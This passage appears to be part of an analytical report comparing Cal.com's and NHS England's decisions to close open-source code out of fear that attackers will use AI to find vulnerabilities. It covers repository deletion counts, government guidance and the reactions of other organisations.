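A department that can't meet the standard has to repair the system or shut it down, rather than hide the code. Secrecy might give a small team time to catch up, but a team that rarely checks its own code also depends more on outsiders to find its flaws. Their reports help only if someone has time to act on them.

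GDS also warns that closure can become "a one-way door". Once code is private, teams stop writing it with outside readers in mind, so it takes more and more work to make it safe to publish again. Cal.com will have the same problem if it wants to reopen its code, because its engineers would first have to check everything they had added while it was private.

The guidance doesn't apply to private companies, but it is a useful test of Cal.com's decision. Cal.com could easily describe a credible attacker who uses AI to find a flaw in the login code and then takes over customers' accounts. The session-token flaw made public in January would have allowed such an attack. The third step would be harder, because Cal.com closed all its production code at once and set no date for a review.

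### What NHS England has done since

NHS England did not change course. Eden wrote in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (shkspr.mobi, 2026) that it had closed nearly 200 repositories by mid-May. Kimmich and John found counts ranging from nearly 200 to more than 850 by 17 May.

Later figures come from a public record of deleted government repositories, kept by a volunteer known as Jonty, who also archived copies of them. The archive covers the whole British government, not just the NHS. List (2026) looked through it in August for *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* and found mostly website code, data analysis for government reports and occasional pieces of server code.

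Näder reported that at least 152 more repositories disappeared from four NHS-related organisations between the start of September and 23 November. About a third of these organisations' repositories had gone since May, and Näder saw no sign of a reversal. The highest figure from May, 850, is either wrong or covers a wider set, because it would be two-thirds of the 1,287 repositories in the earlier count, and a third would be only about 430. Teams also move or delete old projects for ordinary reasons, but the autumn figures suggest that the policy is still in force.

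The "temporary" restriction has lasted almost seven months. GDS has limited power to end it because NHS England has considerable independence and, as Kimmich and John point out, the government enforces its digital standards inconsistently. Eden made a freedom of information request for the reasons behind the decision and was still waiting for an answer in September.

Kimmich and John also doubt that a pause can achieve much, citing the AI Security Institute's finding in July that some open-weight models were only four or five months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. This is a good argument against waiting for the danger to pass, but it doesn't follow that NHS England should reopen the code. If more attackers have capable models, public code becomes riskier unless the NHS has used the pause to find and fix flaws in its code.

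Britain's housing ministry made the opposite choice. *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source* (Stevens, 2026) describes how the ministry published the code of a year-old system that manages data for Homes for Ukraine, a scheme that places refugees with British hosts. The system is in daily use and presumably holds personal details, so it is more like Cal.com's service than a web-page template is. The ministry mainly wanted to let other organisations reuse the code and save money, and it still allows exceptions for security.

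### Companies

No other established company is known to have closed an open-source product because of AI vulnerability hunting, and neither Cal.com nor NHS England has reversed its decision. ITPro's *Will AI ring the death knell for open source?* groups Cal.com with Tailwind, curl, Jazzband and Godot, whose problems were different from Cal.com's. Tailwind, which makes tools for styling websites, lost the web traffic that brought in paying customers, while the other three struggled with large numbers of poor AI-written submissions. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that curl responded by ending its bug bounty, but curl kept its code public.

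Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, told ITPro that some small companies say they have had to close. She didn't name them or say that security was the reason, and she wondered whether their business plans were already weak. Mike McQuaid, who leads Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software on Macs, thinks people exaggerate how many projects are closing their code or winding down.

Secure Agentics, Corbridge's company, comes closest to following Cal.com, but it had no public product to close.

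### How the cases compare

| | Cal.com | NHS England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it closed | The code of one hosted commercial service | Hundreds of repositories, from web templates to code for health services |
| Would the code help an attacker? | Yes, if it matches the live service | In some cases, but probably not in most |
| What stays public | Cal.diy | Repositories with an exemption, and others not yet closed |
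| How long | Until the security situation improves, with no date | "Temporarily", with no date |
| Other possible motive | More revenue from enterprises | Too few staff to maintain public code |

Cal.com had a stronger security case than NHS England, because all the code it closed belonged to a service that holds customers' data. NHS England's order covered a lot of code that is of little use to attackers, so the public lost more for each flaw the order may have hidden. NHS England's decision does make Cal.com's explanation somewhat more believable, because NHS England had nothing to sell and reached the same conclusion after looking at the same AI models. However, its managers could have been wrong for the same reasons as Cal.com.

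There is little evidence that Cal.com influenced anyone. SDLC-8 cites Mythos and doesn't mention Cal.com, and the researchers' warning is enough to explain its timing. The GDS guidance mentions "recent public reporting about organisations restricting access" to their code and warns that others can easily copy such decisions, but it names no organisation. Kimmich and John expect other governments to follow NHS England but give no example of one that has. The only direct link is to Secure Agentics, and Corbridge also gave Mythos and the wider development of AI agents as reasons for the company's rethink.
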